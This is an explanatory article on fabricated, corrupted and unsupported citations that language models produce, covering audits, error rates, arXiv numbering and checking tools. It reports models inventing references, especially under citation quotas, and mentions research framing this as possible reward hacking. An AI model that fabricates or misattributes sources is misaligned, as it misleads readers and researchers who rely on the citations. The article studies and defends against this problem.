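# Fabricated citations in AI-assisted safety research, and how to guard against them

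## What a citation vouches for and how language models get it wrong

A citation identifies another work so that readers can find it and judge the claims that rest on it. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude can write correctly formatted citations to works that don't exist, and can attach the wrong authors or links to real ones. AI safety research, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, is at risk like any field whose authors draft with these models. There seems to be no audit confined to AI safety papers, so most known error rates come from machine learning, computer security, biomedicine and preprints in general.

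Florian Tramèr, who researches machine learning security at ETH Zurich, found one such reference on his Google Scholar profile, which lists citations to his work. The title belonged to a real paper. The author list nearly matched that of one of Tramèr's own papers. The link led to a third, unrelated paper on the preprint repository arXiv. A reader who searched for the title or clicked the link would have found a real paper, and only comparing the title, authors and link would have shown that no such work exists as described.

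Other researchers have discovered fabricated references to their work in the same way. Naddaf and Quill report in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* that Google Scholar notified Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who hunts for faked papers, that a dental journal had cited him. Cabanac did not recognise the paper attributed to him. Its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published.

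### Four kinds of error

Tramèr's reference has two faults. It is a *corrupted citation*, which refers to a real work but gets the authors, title, year, venue or other details wrong. It also has a *mismatched identifier*, an arXiv number, link or other code that leads to a different work or to nothing. A *fabricated citation* refers to a work that does not exist. An *unsupported citation* describes a real work correctly, but the work does not support the claim it is cited for. For example, a paper on deception in one small model might be cited as evidence about AI systems in general.

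Corrupted citations are easiest to see in a structured record. Authors who write in LaTeX, the usual typesetting system in computer science, keep each reference as a *BibTeX entry*, a list of labelled fields that the software turns into a formatted reference. Here is a correct entry for the paper that introduced MMLU, a well-known multiple-choice test for language models:

```
@inproceedings{hendrycks2021measuring,
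  author    = {Hendrycks, Dan and Burns, Collin and Basart, Steven
               and Zou, Andy and Mazeika, Mantas and Song, Dawn
               and Steinhardt, Jacob},
  title     = {Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding},
  booktitle = {International Conference on Learning Representations},
  year      = {2021}
}
```

GPTZero, which sells a detector for such errors, lists a paper that cites this work with the first three authors right and several later ones wrong. The reference gives Andy Zou as "Andy Critch" and Dawn Song as "Dawn Ippolito", and it includes Florian Tramèr, who had no part in the cited work. Critch, Ippolito and Tramèr are all surnames of real researchers in neighbouring fields, which is why the list looks right to someone who half knows the literature.

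Researchers draw the line between corrupted and fabricated references in different places. Aaron Tay, head of data services at the library of Singapore Management University, calls a reference a "ghost" whether it was invented outright or assembled from real-looking parts. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, treats a discrepancy as an ordinary error if it still leads to the intended work, and as a fabrication if it identifies a different one. *CiteAnchor* (2026), which describes a detection tool, calls both invented papers and garbled real ones "hallucinated citations". Two audits of the same reference list can therefore report different rates. A workable rule is to call a reference corrupted if a reader can still tell which real work it means. Tramèr's example is a borderline case under this rule, because its title points to one paper and its author list almost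 points to another.

Readers assume that a cited work exists, that the author consulted it, and that it supports the sentence it is attached to. With a fabricated citation, all three assumptions are false. With a corrupted citation, the work exists, but getting the names wrong casts doubt on whether the author read it, since the correct names are on the paper's first page. The author may still have read the paper carefully and then let a chatbot type the entry. A mismatched identifier mainly keeps readers from checking the source, and it suggests that the author never followed the link. An unsupported citation can pass every lookup because its details are all correct, even though the work doesn't support the sentence.

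A reference needs two checks. An *existence check* tests whether the work exists and matches the details in the reference, and software can do most of it. A *support check* tests whether the work backs the sentence that cites it, so someone or something has to read the work.

### How a model writes a reference from memory

Suppose a user asks a model with no search tool for a paper on a narrow subject. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), adds a likely one to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. References follow a rigid format, which starts with a surname and continues with initials, a year, a title built from the subject's usual vocabulary, a venue where such papers tend to appear, and page numbers. If the training text contained this particular reference many times, the most likely token at each step is usually the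 correct one. If it didn't, a surname is still the most likely thing to come next, so the model supplies one without looking anything up, and the format has no slot for "unknown". Each choice also affects the next, so a wrong surname near the start makes that person's usual co-authors more likely to appear.

This is *citing from memory*, and *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) gives a clear example. Asked for papers on a technique in marketing, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 returned a reference to a 2010 journal article that does not exist. Niimi traced some of the surnames to one real study, the opening of the title to a second and the journal to a third. The model made up the rest of the title and the numbers.

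If this account is right, a model should do well on famous papers and badly on obscure ones. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, tested that on 9,108 papers from eight disciplines. They gave three models each paper's title and year and asked for the authors. Their error score takes all the names on either the true list or the model's list and computes the share that are not on both:

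$$\text{error} = \frac{H + U}{M + H + U}$$

Here *M* is the number of matching names, *H* the number the model invented and *U* the number it left out. If a paper has four authors and a model names four people, two of them correctly, the error is 4/6, or 67%. For papers with at most two citations, the average error exceeded 98% in all three models. For the most-cited papers, it fell to 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, and to 17% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

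Most papers are obscure by this standard. In the collection of 1.92 million papers that Zhong and colleagues sampled, the median paper had seven citations. A safety preprint from last month presumably has fewer, though none of the papers tested was that recent. The test was also harsh because the prompt gave the models no way to decline. All three models are more than a year old.

In a second experiment, the same group showed GPT-4o a paper's true author list beside three lists from other papers in the same field and asked it to choose the right one. Even for papers with at most two citations, it scored 79% after correction for guessing, so it had evidently retained something about these authors that it could not produce unprompted. This is of limited help in practice, because a model reviewing its own invented reference does not have the true one for comparison.

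Within a single reference, models also get some fields wrong more often than others. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, had nine fairly small open models write 108,000 references on computer science topics and checked each field separately. When a model had to supply fifteen references at once, it got the authors right less than 14% of the time, while seven of the nine models got between 29% and 40% of the titles right. Niimi found that titles and first authors are among the earliest details a model retains. The two results are consistent if models often get the first author right but not the later ones. Zhong and colleagues saw this pattern in GPT-4o, which missed the first author 42% of the time and the tenth author 71% of the time in answers with at least one correct name. It also added false names to short lists, giving single-author papers an average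 of 2.5 authors, 2.3 of them false. We should therefore expect models to write references like the MMLU one above, with a real title and a partly invented author list.

Chen and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on one model's internal activity to spot errors in individual citation fields, such as author and title. Each classifier worked on its own field but was close to chance on the others. At least in that model, there was no general signal that a developer could use to detect false references.

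Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved that a model with well-calibrated probabilities must get wrong a certain share of arbitrary facts of the kind that appear only once in its training text. They found no statistical reason why a model must get facts wrong if they tend to appear more than once, and gave references to publications as an example. But this exception may not cover rarely cited papers. When Zhong and colleagues searched two open training collections for paper titles together with first authors, papers with fewer than five citations hardly appeared.

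Part of the trouble comes from post-training, the later stage in which developers tune the raw model to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Naboulsi put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve versions of open models, some raw and some post-trained, with and without a request for citations. The request sharply raised fabrication in the post-trained versions but not in the raw ones, and the difference between the two effects was 47.8 percentage points. One possible cause is that post-training rewards answers that look well sourced, since a rater who does not check cannot tell a false reference from a true one. But a model that had simply learned to follow instructions would also supply references when asked, so Naboulsi leaves the question open. Whatever the cause, asking a model without a search tool to cite its sources can lead it to fabricate more.

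The best current models do far better on at least one kind of reference. *NitiBench+* (2026), a test on Thai law, measured how often models cite nonexistent sections of statutes when they answer from memory. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did so in 3 of 3,995 citations, while rates in one group of small Thai models reached 24%. Statutes are easier to cite correctly, though, because they form a closed set of texts that lawyers copy repeatedly, and most research papers are not copied this way.

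### What changes when something looks the reference up

The remedy is to take citation details from a bibliographic record instead of from the model. Most journal articles have a DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that redirects to the work's page. Crossref, a membership organisation of publishers, registers most of these codes and stores the title, authors and date the publisher supplies with each. OpenAlex is a free catalogue that combines such records from many sources, and Semantic Scholar is a free academic search engine with its own catalogue. All three accept automated queries, so a program can check a long reference list in minutes.

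Tay describes how an academic search tool can use such a catalogue. The tool finds relevant records and gives each one a tag. The model then drafts an answer, citing only by tag. An ordinary script checks every tag in the draft against the records found, sends the draft back if any tag is unknown, and prints the references from the records. Because the model never writes an author's name, it can't invent one. Tay ran 100 references from two such tools, Consensus and Undermind, through a checker and found no fabrications. Fourteen had small errors, mostly in the year or venue, which probably came from the catalogues. The test was informal and used a single checker, but the result is consistent with the design. The design doesn't prevent unsupported citations, because the model can still attach a correct tag to a claim that the paper never makes.

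The same catalogues can also be used to check existing references. Chen and colleagues looked up each reference in OpenAlex by DOI if it had one. Otherwise they searched for the title and picked the best match on title, first author and year from the top ten results. Some real works still failed because the catalogue had not indexed them yet or listed the journal version when the reference cited the preprint. A second pass with web search resolved many of these cases, and two human reviewers agreed with 93% of a sample of the final labels. A failed lookup is therefore a reason to check a reference further, but it does not prove that the reference was made up.

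The errors a program finds also depend on how it looks up the reference. Given Tramèr's reference, a program that starts from the link retrieves the unrelated third paper and finds every detail wrong. A program that starts from the title retrieves the real paper and finds that the authors and link are wrong. A program that tests only whether the link works finds no errors.

### Why an invented arXiv number often opens a real page

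That last program fails especially often on arXiv because of how arXiv numbers its papers. Since January 2015, every identifier has had two digits for the year, two for the month, a point, and a five-digit sequence number that starts at 00001 each month. A paper from September 2026 thus has a number of the form 2609.NNNNN. The numbers are assigned in order, so the used ones fill the low end of each month's range without gaps.

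Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions that month. There are 99,999 possible sequence numbers, so the chance that a random one belongs to a paper is about

$$\frac{40{,}363}{99{,}999} \approx 0.40$$

The true figure is a little lower because the count includes submissions that moderators reject. It is also rising, and Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) gives 42,152 for October.

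A model's invented numbers are more likely than random digits to match a real paper, because they resemble the numbers in its training text. In September 2024 arXiv received 20,569 submissions, so nearly all the numbers in use for that month begin with 0 or 1. A model that has learned this and invents the remaining four digits will match a real paper almost every time. For September 2016, with 9,869 submissions, the model only needs to start with 0. A false number is more likely to match a real paper if the month is older and better known.

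A working DOI doesn't show that an arXiv citation is correct. arXiv forms each paper's DOI by adding a fixed prefix to the paper's number, so if an invented number belongs to another paper, the DOI opens that paper's page. The only useful test is to compare the title and authors on the page with those in the reference.

### Citation errors before language models

People were careless with references long before language models. In the early 2000s Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Read before you cite!*, studied a famous physics paper with 4,300 citations, of which 196 contained a misprint. Only 45 of the misprints were distinct, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. Two people who each mistype one digit of a four-digit page number will rarely make the same error, so the repeats show that authors had copied the reference from someone else's list. If everyone who made a new misprint had worked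 from the original, the share of citing authors who did so would be about 45/196, or 23%. A fuller model, which allows for people who copy a reference and add their own misprint, gave similar figures, and Simkin and Roychowdhury settled on roughly 20%. They counted even consulting a reliable database as reading. The weak point is their assumption that people who copy a reference have not read the paper, which they argue is mostly true but could not observe. Earlier estimates of copying vary widely. *Theory of citing* (2011) mentions one study that put it at 23% and another, of only seven papers, that put it at 86%.

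References to nonexistent works are also old. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, discusses one that had collected 43 citations in Google Scholar, and argues that such references circulated before chatbots. Language models have increased the supply. A copied misprint repeats an earlier mistake in citing a real paper, whereas a model can fabricate a citation without an earlier mistake or a real paper. Zhao et al. (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, put the number of hallucinated citations in 2025 alone at 146,932. Once these are published, later authors can copy them.

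## Thirteen models asked to cite from memory

In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran one of the largest tests of citing from memory. They asked thirteen models for references in 40 fields of computer science, taken from arXiv's subject categories, and looked up every title the models gave. They found no match for 50.29% of the references overall. The rate ranged from 14.23% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.93% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B.

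The prompt gave the model the role of a senior academic research assistant, named a field and a representative paper, and requested 10, 20 or 30 related references. The model had to supply each reference's authors, title, venue, year and type, but could leave the link and DOI empty. It had to return exactly the number requested, without explanations or apologies, so a model that could recall only six suitable papers had no permitted way to report the shortfall. The prompt also requested "realistic and credible references", wording that doesn't strictly require real ones. The number requested had no consistent effect on the results. The study was designed to collect 375,440 references, but some answers were badly formatted, so the rates are based on the 331,809 that the program could read.

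Xu and colleagues judged each reference by its title alone. Their program searched for the title in a copy of DBLP, a computer science bibliography, then in Google Scholar, then in ordinary Google results. It compared the title with the closest match by edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The program counted a reference as valid if the similarity was above 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. A 60-character title could therefore have about five wrong characters and still pass.

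The program did not check authors, year or venue, so the MMLU reference with "Andy Critch" in its author list would pass. The rates therefore include fabricated citations and badly garbled titles, but not corrupted citations with correct titles. Within those limits, the program was accurate. A manual check found that 392 of 400 rejected references were invalid, and that all 400 in a sample of accepted references were real.

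| Model | Released | References with no matching title |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | August 2025 | 14.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 21.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 23.5% |
| Kimi K2 | September 2025 | 41.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 45.8% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 59.5% |
| ERNIE 4.5 (21B) | June 2025 | 71.9% |
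| UI-TARS 1.5 (7B) | April 2025 | 78.6% |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 80.0% |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 87.5% |
| Hunyuan-A13B | June 2025 | 94.9% |

The ranking does not measure general ability. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the strongest models of their time, yet more than half of their references failed. Several of the models near the bottom are small models that few people would choose for writing a paper, so the highest failure rates are weak evidence about the tools researchers actually used. All thirteen models are now more than a year old.

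### Fields closest to AI safety

arXiv has no category for AI safety. Authors post technical safety work mainly under Artificial Intelligence, Machine Learning, and Computation and Language, work on attacks and defences under Cryptography and Security, and much of the work on governance under Computers and Society. Xu and colleagues report these rates for the five categories:

| Field | All 13 models | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
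|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation and Language | 28.8% | 8.4% | 1.6% | 38.8% | 20.6% |
| Machine Learning | 41.9% | 22.2% | 15.0% | 32.4% | 45.9% |
| Artificial Intelligence | 57.3% | 8.9% | 25.5% | 70.0% | 72.7% |
| Cryptography and Security | 60.0% | 5.8% | 46.4% | 47.1% | 74.3% |
| Computers and Society | 62.2% | 9.7% | 96.9% | 57.2% | 80.6% |

Computation and Language had the lowest average of all 40 fields, and Digital Libraries had the highest, at 80.2%. One model's result in one field should be interpreted cautiously. Claude Sonnet 4 failed on 1.6% of references in one field and 96.9% in another, a gap that is hard to explain by how well it knew the two literatures. The representative papers in the prompts probably had a large effect. Grok 4 Fast got every reference in Artificial Intelligence wrong, and a manual check showed that it had assembled most of them from parts of the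 papers in its prompt.

The year attached to a reference predicted more consistently whether it was invalid. Of the references that models dated to 2000, 27.6% were invalid, compared with 98.75% of those dated 2025. Models released in 2025 were trained on few papers from that year, and models also generate the date when they fabricate a paper, so the comparison mixes two effects. Both are bad for AI safety, where much of the literature is only a few years old.

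### What search and step-by-step reasoning changed

Xu and colleagues also ran the prompts with web search and step-by-step reasoning switched on. The average failure rate across the models rose slightly, from 52.65% to 54.78%. For nine of the thirteen models, the rate changed by less than one percentage point. GPT-5's rate rose from 42.5% to 59.0%, while ERNIE's fell from 75.8% to 68.1%.

A model that looks up papers should not fail at nearly the same rate as one that doesn't. The most likely explanation is that many of the models never searched. Xu and colleagues reached all of them through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, and they warn that its settings may not turn on each developer's own search tools. They also switched search and reasoning on together, so their results don't show what either did alone. Tests of whether models with working search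 can fill in a detailed record are better evidence of what search does.

### Why the same model gets several rates

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, audited ten small and mid-sized models on four subjects and found fabrication rates from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The rate was lowest in natural language processing and AI (26.6%) and highest in structural engineering (50.1%). The 25 AI topics include alignment techniques for large language models, reinforcement learning from human feedback (training models on people's ratings) and safety benchmarks. This makes the audit the nearest thing to a test on AI safety literature, although Naser gives no separate rate for those topics.

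Two models appear in both studies. DeepSeek-V3.1 failed on 14.2% of references in the test by Xu and colleagues and 28.9% in Naser's, while Llama 4 Maverick failed on 45.8% and 33.5%. Misra and Udandarao (2026), in *Detecting Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Model Outputs*, put Llama 4 Maverick at about 21%, but they checked only about 50 references per model, so chance alone could move that figure by about 11 points either way. They also counted partly correct references separately, which left some errors out of the figure.

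Much of the disagreement comes from where each study draws the line. Naser searched three catalogues for each reference and scored the best match out of 100:

$$\text{score} = 60\,T + 20\,A + 20\,Y$$

Here *T* is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. *A* measures the overlap in authors and *Y* the agreement in year, each from 0 to 1. A reference that scores 80 or more counts as real. If a model cites a real paper with the right authors and year but drops the subtitle, so that the titles share six words out of ten, the score is 36 + 20 + 20 = 76 and the reference counts as hallucinated.

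References that scored between 65 and 79 make up 58.3% of those counted as fabricated in Naser's headline rates. When a model with web search examined 75 of them, it classified 71 as genuine. Counting every reference in this range as real lowers the overall rate from 41.7% to 17.4%. DeepSeek-V3.1 drops to 14.0% and Llama 4 Maverick to 11.8%, which reverses their order. The lower figures are closer to a rate of fabricated citations because the higher ones also include many corrupted citations.

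Gaps in the catalogues push the rates up as well. In Naser's sample of 75 references with the lowest scores, 8 were real. Xu and colleagues reduced this problem by falling back on a general web search, which finds technical reports and new preprints that catalogues miss. AI safety has many such sources, including blog posts and reports from AI companies, so a checker that relies on catalogues alone would probably flag more real references as fabricated there than in medicine.

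The fabrication rate also depends on how obscure the topic is. Naser describes an experiment by Linardon and colleagues in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression and 28% to 29% on less familiar disorders. An average over many topics therefore depends on how many obscure ones the researchers included, and the rate on a specialist's own topic may be well above that average.

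### How the request affects the answer

Naser asked for "seminal" papers in some prompts and for recent advances in others. The failure rate was 55.0% for the older classics and 74.1% for recent work, which every model handled worse. Both figures exceed the 41.7% average for all references in the study. That average presumably includes Naser's other prompts, in which models picked papers from a supplied list, so the headline rates probably understate how often these models fail when citing from memory.

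The prompts also instructed models to cite only papers they were confident existed, and to list at least eight. A model confident in only five could not follow both instructions. The high failure rates show that a warning in the prompt is weak protection, at least when the prompt also sets a minimum number of citations.

Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of such demands more directly. They had four systems (Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot) write 36 academic-style documents under looser or stricter citation requirements, then checked the references against Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv. Documents written under stricter requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references, while those written without constraints more often contained unsupported claims about concepts. The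 sample is small, but the increase in bad references agrees with Naboulsi's finding that asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in post-trained models.

Authors should still ask for citations, because a false statement is no less false without a reference, and it gives the reader nothing to look up. The result is better taken as a warning against quotas such as "support every sentence with a reference", which push a model to cite more than it can reliably recall.

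Naser goes further and argues that models fabricate references only when someone asks for them, based on a control condition in which ten models gave 3,030 answers without a single formal citation. But the instructions for that condition told the models not to cite any papers, authors or references. The result shows that the models followed the instruction. It doesn't show what they would do in a conversation where nobody mentions citations.

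### Newer models

The best-known early figures come from *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), by Walters and Wilder. They had ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics and tried to find all 636 works it cited. As Naser recounts, 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% from GPT-4 were fabricated. People still quote both figures, though the models are more than three years old.

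*The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated that test in a review of 50 well-known claims about language models. It covered 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026, and is the main evidence on research references from models released in the second half of 2026. Given the original prompts, GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated a citation, though some other models still did. Queen and Zou fitted a trend across release dates and classed the 2023 finding as expired, meaning the fitted effect had fallen to a fifth or less of its original size (a fifth of GPT-3.5's 55% is 11%).

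A harder test produced worse results, though its newest model dates from May 2026. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages in published biomedical papers and asked models without web search to supply it. Any real paper was acceptable, whether or not it supported the passage. The five models first released in 2026 fabricated 35.3% of their answers and got every checked field right in only 31.8%.

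The two results can both be right. A model writing a short review of a broad topic can choose to cite the famous works it remembers, but a model filling a gap in someone else's paragraph has to find a source for a narrow point. Fifty of the 69 passages had also contained a fabricated reference in print, so the set may lean towards points that are hard to source. Safety researchers who ask a current model for "a citation for this sentence" are closer to the second situation and should not count on the low rates that Queen and Zou found.

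Topaz and colleagues also let models decline, which the prompt used by Xu and colleagues did not allow. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the time, saying that it could not supply reliable details, and this helped give it the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models, 10.2%. When it did offer a reference, the reference was fabricated 21.3% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9% of the time, and no other model did so more than 3% of the time.

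Their results also show that checking only titles can miss many errors. Claude Opus 4.6 named a real paper with a working identifier in 77.6% of responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 76.6%. Among those references, Opus 4.6 got the authors right 78.7% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 only 28.7%. The usual error was a correct first author followed by invented co-authors. Some models also gave real titles the wrong identifiers. One paired the title of a heart study with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper.

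### From a model's output to a reference list

These rates overstate how often fabricated references are published, because they describe references that no author has checked. A researcher who drafts with a model will recognise some of its references as wrong, fail to find others, and replace both. Most researchers also take many references from their own collection or a search engine instead of a model's memory. Xu and colleagues found at least one invalid reference in only 1.07% of the accepted conference papers they audited. That is far below 14%, but it could reflect careful checking, light use of models, or both.

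The benchmark rates are more useful for working out how good the checking has to be. Suppose a model supplies all *n* references in a paper, a share *r* of them are bad, and the author's checks catch a share *c* of the bad ones. The expected number left is

$$n \times r \times (1 - c)$$

For a list of 40 references at the best rate in the benchmark, *n* × *r* is 40 × 0.1423, or about 5.7 bad entries. To leave one bad entry per ten papers, the author can let through 0.1 per paper, so *c* must be

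$$1 - \frac{0.1}{5.69} \approx 0.982$$

The checks must therefore catch about 98% of the fabricated entries. If the model supplies only half the list, the requirement falls only slightly, to 96.5%. Topaz and colleagues found a fabrication rate of 35.3% for models released in 2026. At that rate, a full list would have about 14 fabricated entries, and the checks would have to catch 99.3% of them.

Asking a model whether a reference is real falls far short of this standard. Xu and colleagues gave each of their thirteen models 50 valid references and 50 invalid ones that had appeared in published papers, and asked it to judge each one. The average model caught 46% of the invalid references, which would leave about three undetected in the list of 40, and wrongly rejected 70% of the valid ones. These are the same older models, with the same doubtful search settings, so newer models may judge better.

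Repeating the question works better, because invented references tend to change from one run to the next while real ones recur. In Naser's audit, 88.9% of the references that a model gave in at least two of three runs matched a real work, compared with 28.6% of those it gave only once. When at least three models gave the same reference, 95.6% matched. At that rate, a list of 40 would still contain up to about two bad entries, and the method also discards real but obscure papers that only one model cites.

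Looking up every title in outside sources could reach 98%, but a small trial cannot prove that it does. Although Xu and colleagues found no fabricated references among 400 that their program had accepted, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/400, or 0.75%, at the usual 95% confidence level. About 34 references in the example list are good and would pass, so a rate of 0.75% would leave roughly one fabricated reference in every four papers. To show that a checker leaves no more than one in every ten papers, someone would have to examine about 1,000 accepted references by hand and find that all of them are real.

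## Models with web search asked for reference entries

Xu and colleagues could not be sure that their models had searched, even with search switched on. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) largely avoided this problem in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*. They had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash each write BibTeX entries for 931 real papers, and ran each model through its developer's own interface and search tool. The models used search for 97.4% of the 2,793 entries.

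The request gave the paper's title and first author (or both authors, if there were two), but no year, venue or DOI. The models only had to find that paper and report its details, not choose what to cite. A researcher who already knows a paper and wants an entry for it would ask for the same thing.

Rao and Callison-Burch scored nine fields: entry type, authors, title, year, venue, volume, issue number, pages and DOI. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were right in every field. Of all fields, 10.1% were missing, 3.5% were partly correct, 1.8% were invented, and 1.0% came from another paper or the wrong version of the right one.

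An entry had about 8.3 fields that applied to it. If errors fell at random, the share of fully correct entries would be about

$$0.836^{8.3} \approx 0.23$$

The real share was more than twice that, so the errors cluster in some entries and leave others clean.

The scoring behind the 50.9% figure was strict about small errors but lenient about authors. An entry failed if its title differed slightly from the record or if it lacked an issue number, which few readers would notice was missing. For authors, the main score checked only the first surname, which was already in the request. Requiring every surname to match lowered author accuracy from 90.7% to 79.6%. Many of the entries that failed this stricter test had shortened author lists or differently formatted names, but about 40% had extra authors or mostly wrong ones.

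### Separating memory from search

The papers came from 40 venues in AI, medicine, materials science and quantum computing, in three tiers. The popular papers were the most cited ones from 2010 to 2022, which a model may well have memorised. The little-cited papers, from 2015 to 2025, were in the bottom quarter of their venue by citations, so a model was less likely to know them. The recent papers dated from 2025 and 2026, mostly after the models' training data ended, so a model had to rely on search. If search made up for gaps in memory, accuracy would be about the same in all three tiers. The share of correct fields instead fell by 27.7 percentage points from popular to recent papers:

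| Tier | Papers | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 393 | 91.7% | 93.4% | 93.1% | 92.7% |
| Little cited | 347 | 81.4% | 77.8% | 86.8% | 82.0% |
| Recent | 191 | 56.9% | 54.7% | 83.4% | 65.0% |

Depending on the model, 60% to 68% of entries for popular papers were fully correct, compared with 23% to 39% for recent ones. DOIs were correct 90.0% of the time for popular papers but only 52.2% for recent ones, which matters because many checking programs start from the DOI.

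Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. Some direct evidence comes from GPT-5, which skipped the search for 49 entries, all but one of them for popular papers, and still got 85.1% of the fields right. Rao and Callison-Burch also describe models that find the right paper and then reconstruct its details from memory instead of copying them, though the developers' interfaces don't show where each value came from.

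However, famous papers are easier to find as well as to remember, because many web pages repeat their details. The tiers therefore can't fully separate the effects of search and memory. Gemini's result suggests that search quality matters a lot, since it lost only 9.7 points between popular and recent papers while the other two models lost more than 34.

### AI papers from 2025 and 2026

GPT-5 got 59.7% of the fields right for AI papers from 2025 and 34.6% for those from 2026. Its training data ended in October 2024, so it can't have memorised either group. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the drop to search indexes that did not yet cover the newer papers. They drew their sample in March 2026, when the catalogue they used had not yet indexed most of that year's AI conference papers.

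AI safety authors should therefore expect the worst entries for their newest references, even from a model that searches. The exact figures are uncertain, partly because the recent AI tier had only 49 papers across both years. The benchmark also counted a preprint's details as correct only if its records included the preprint, which was true of just 5 of the 247 AI papers first sampled. A model that described an ICML paper as an arXiv preprint was marked wrong on the venue. Safety researchers often cite the preprint on purpose, and its arXiv page has a complete record from the first day, so 34.6% is probably too pessimistic an estimate for them.

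### Results from later models

All three models now have successors. The best sign of improvement comes from *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026), in which Hell, Vovk and colleagues asked models with search for reading lists on eight physics projects. Of 641 references from mid-2025 models, they classed 3% as nonexistent and 64% as real papers with at least one wrong detail. In July 2026 they repeated one project with ChatGPT Pro 5.5, and all 40 references they checked were correct, though with so small a sample the true error rate could still be as high as 7.5%.

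The 3% fabrication rate may be too low. Hell and colleagues looked up each reference by its DOI first and searched for the title only if neither the DOI nor the link worked. For 54 references, the title, first author, year and journal all differed from the record they found. Some of these could be fabricated citations with a DOI or link that belongs to another paper. If all of them were, the rate would be 12%.

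### A replaced paper and a wrong page number

Rao and Callison-Burch describe two patterns of failure. In the first, the model returns a different paper's entry. They asked GPT-5 for a cancer study and got another study by the same first author from the same year:

| Field | Paper requested | GPT-5's entry |
|---|---|---|
| First author | Yamashita | Yamashita |
| Year | 2016 | 2016 |
| Title | Impact of relapse site on oncological outcomes after radical nephroureterectomy | Clinical implications of intravesical recurrence after radical nephroureterectomy |
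| Venue | Journal of Clinical Oncology | International Journal of Urology |
| Volume | 34 | 23 |
| Pages | 426 | 378–384 |

In the second pattern, only one field is wrong. Gemini 3 Flash gave the right title, authors, year and venue for a 2012 paper on social circles by Julian McAuley and Jure Leskovec, but listed the pages as 539–547 instead of 548–556. Both ranges are nine pages long, and the wrong one ends on the page before the paper starts.

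A program that looks up the paper will easily catch the wrong pages, but it may well pass GPT-5's entry, because that entry describes a real paper. Someone has to compare the entry with the paper the author meant to cite, or read the cited paper and notice that it doesn't support the sentence. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest checking author, venue and year to catch replaced papers. Comparing titles is safer, because in this example the first author and year match and only the venue would reveal the replacement.

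Small errors were far more common than replacements. Of the 1,372 entries with any error, 895 had only one or two wrong fields, and Rao and Callison-Burch counted 14 as replaced by another paper. To count as a replacement, an entry needed at least three fields that clearly came from a different source. The cancer study only just qualified, because the scoring labelled its volume, issue and pages as invented rather than taken from another source. Some of the 463 entries with mixed errors may therefore be replacements too.

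### Repairing an entry from a database record

To repair the entries, Rao and Callison-Burch built clibib, a program that takes a DOI, arXiv number or other identifier and returns the matching BibTeX entry. It gets the record from a server run by the makers of Zotero, a free reference manager, or from Crossref if the server finds nothing. It uses no language model, but it copies any mistake in the record. It also accepts titles, but its download page, PyPI's *clibib*, warns that title searches can return the wrong paper and recommends finding the DOI first.

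The repair works in two stages, the first of which is the ordinary draft:

1. The model searches the web and writes a draft entry.
2. A script gives clibib the paper's link, or its DOI or title if there is no link, and receives a record.
3. The script compares titles. If they share less than 30% of their distinct words, leaving out common ones, it discards the record and keeps the draft.
4. Otherwise the model, now without any tools, receives the draft and the record side by side. If the titles match, it must use the record's values and keep its own only where the record has a gap.

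This raised the share of fully correct entries from 50.9% to 78.3%, and the share of correct fields from 83.6% to 91.5%.

Rao and Callison-Burch also tried a single stage, in which the model could call clibib while it searched. It had to find the identifier, fetch the record and write the entry in one process. Google's interface did not allow this combination, so they tested only GPT-5 and Claude. The share of correct fields rose less:

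| Model | Draft | One stage | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.4% | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.2% |
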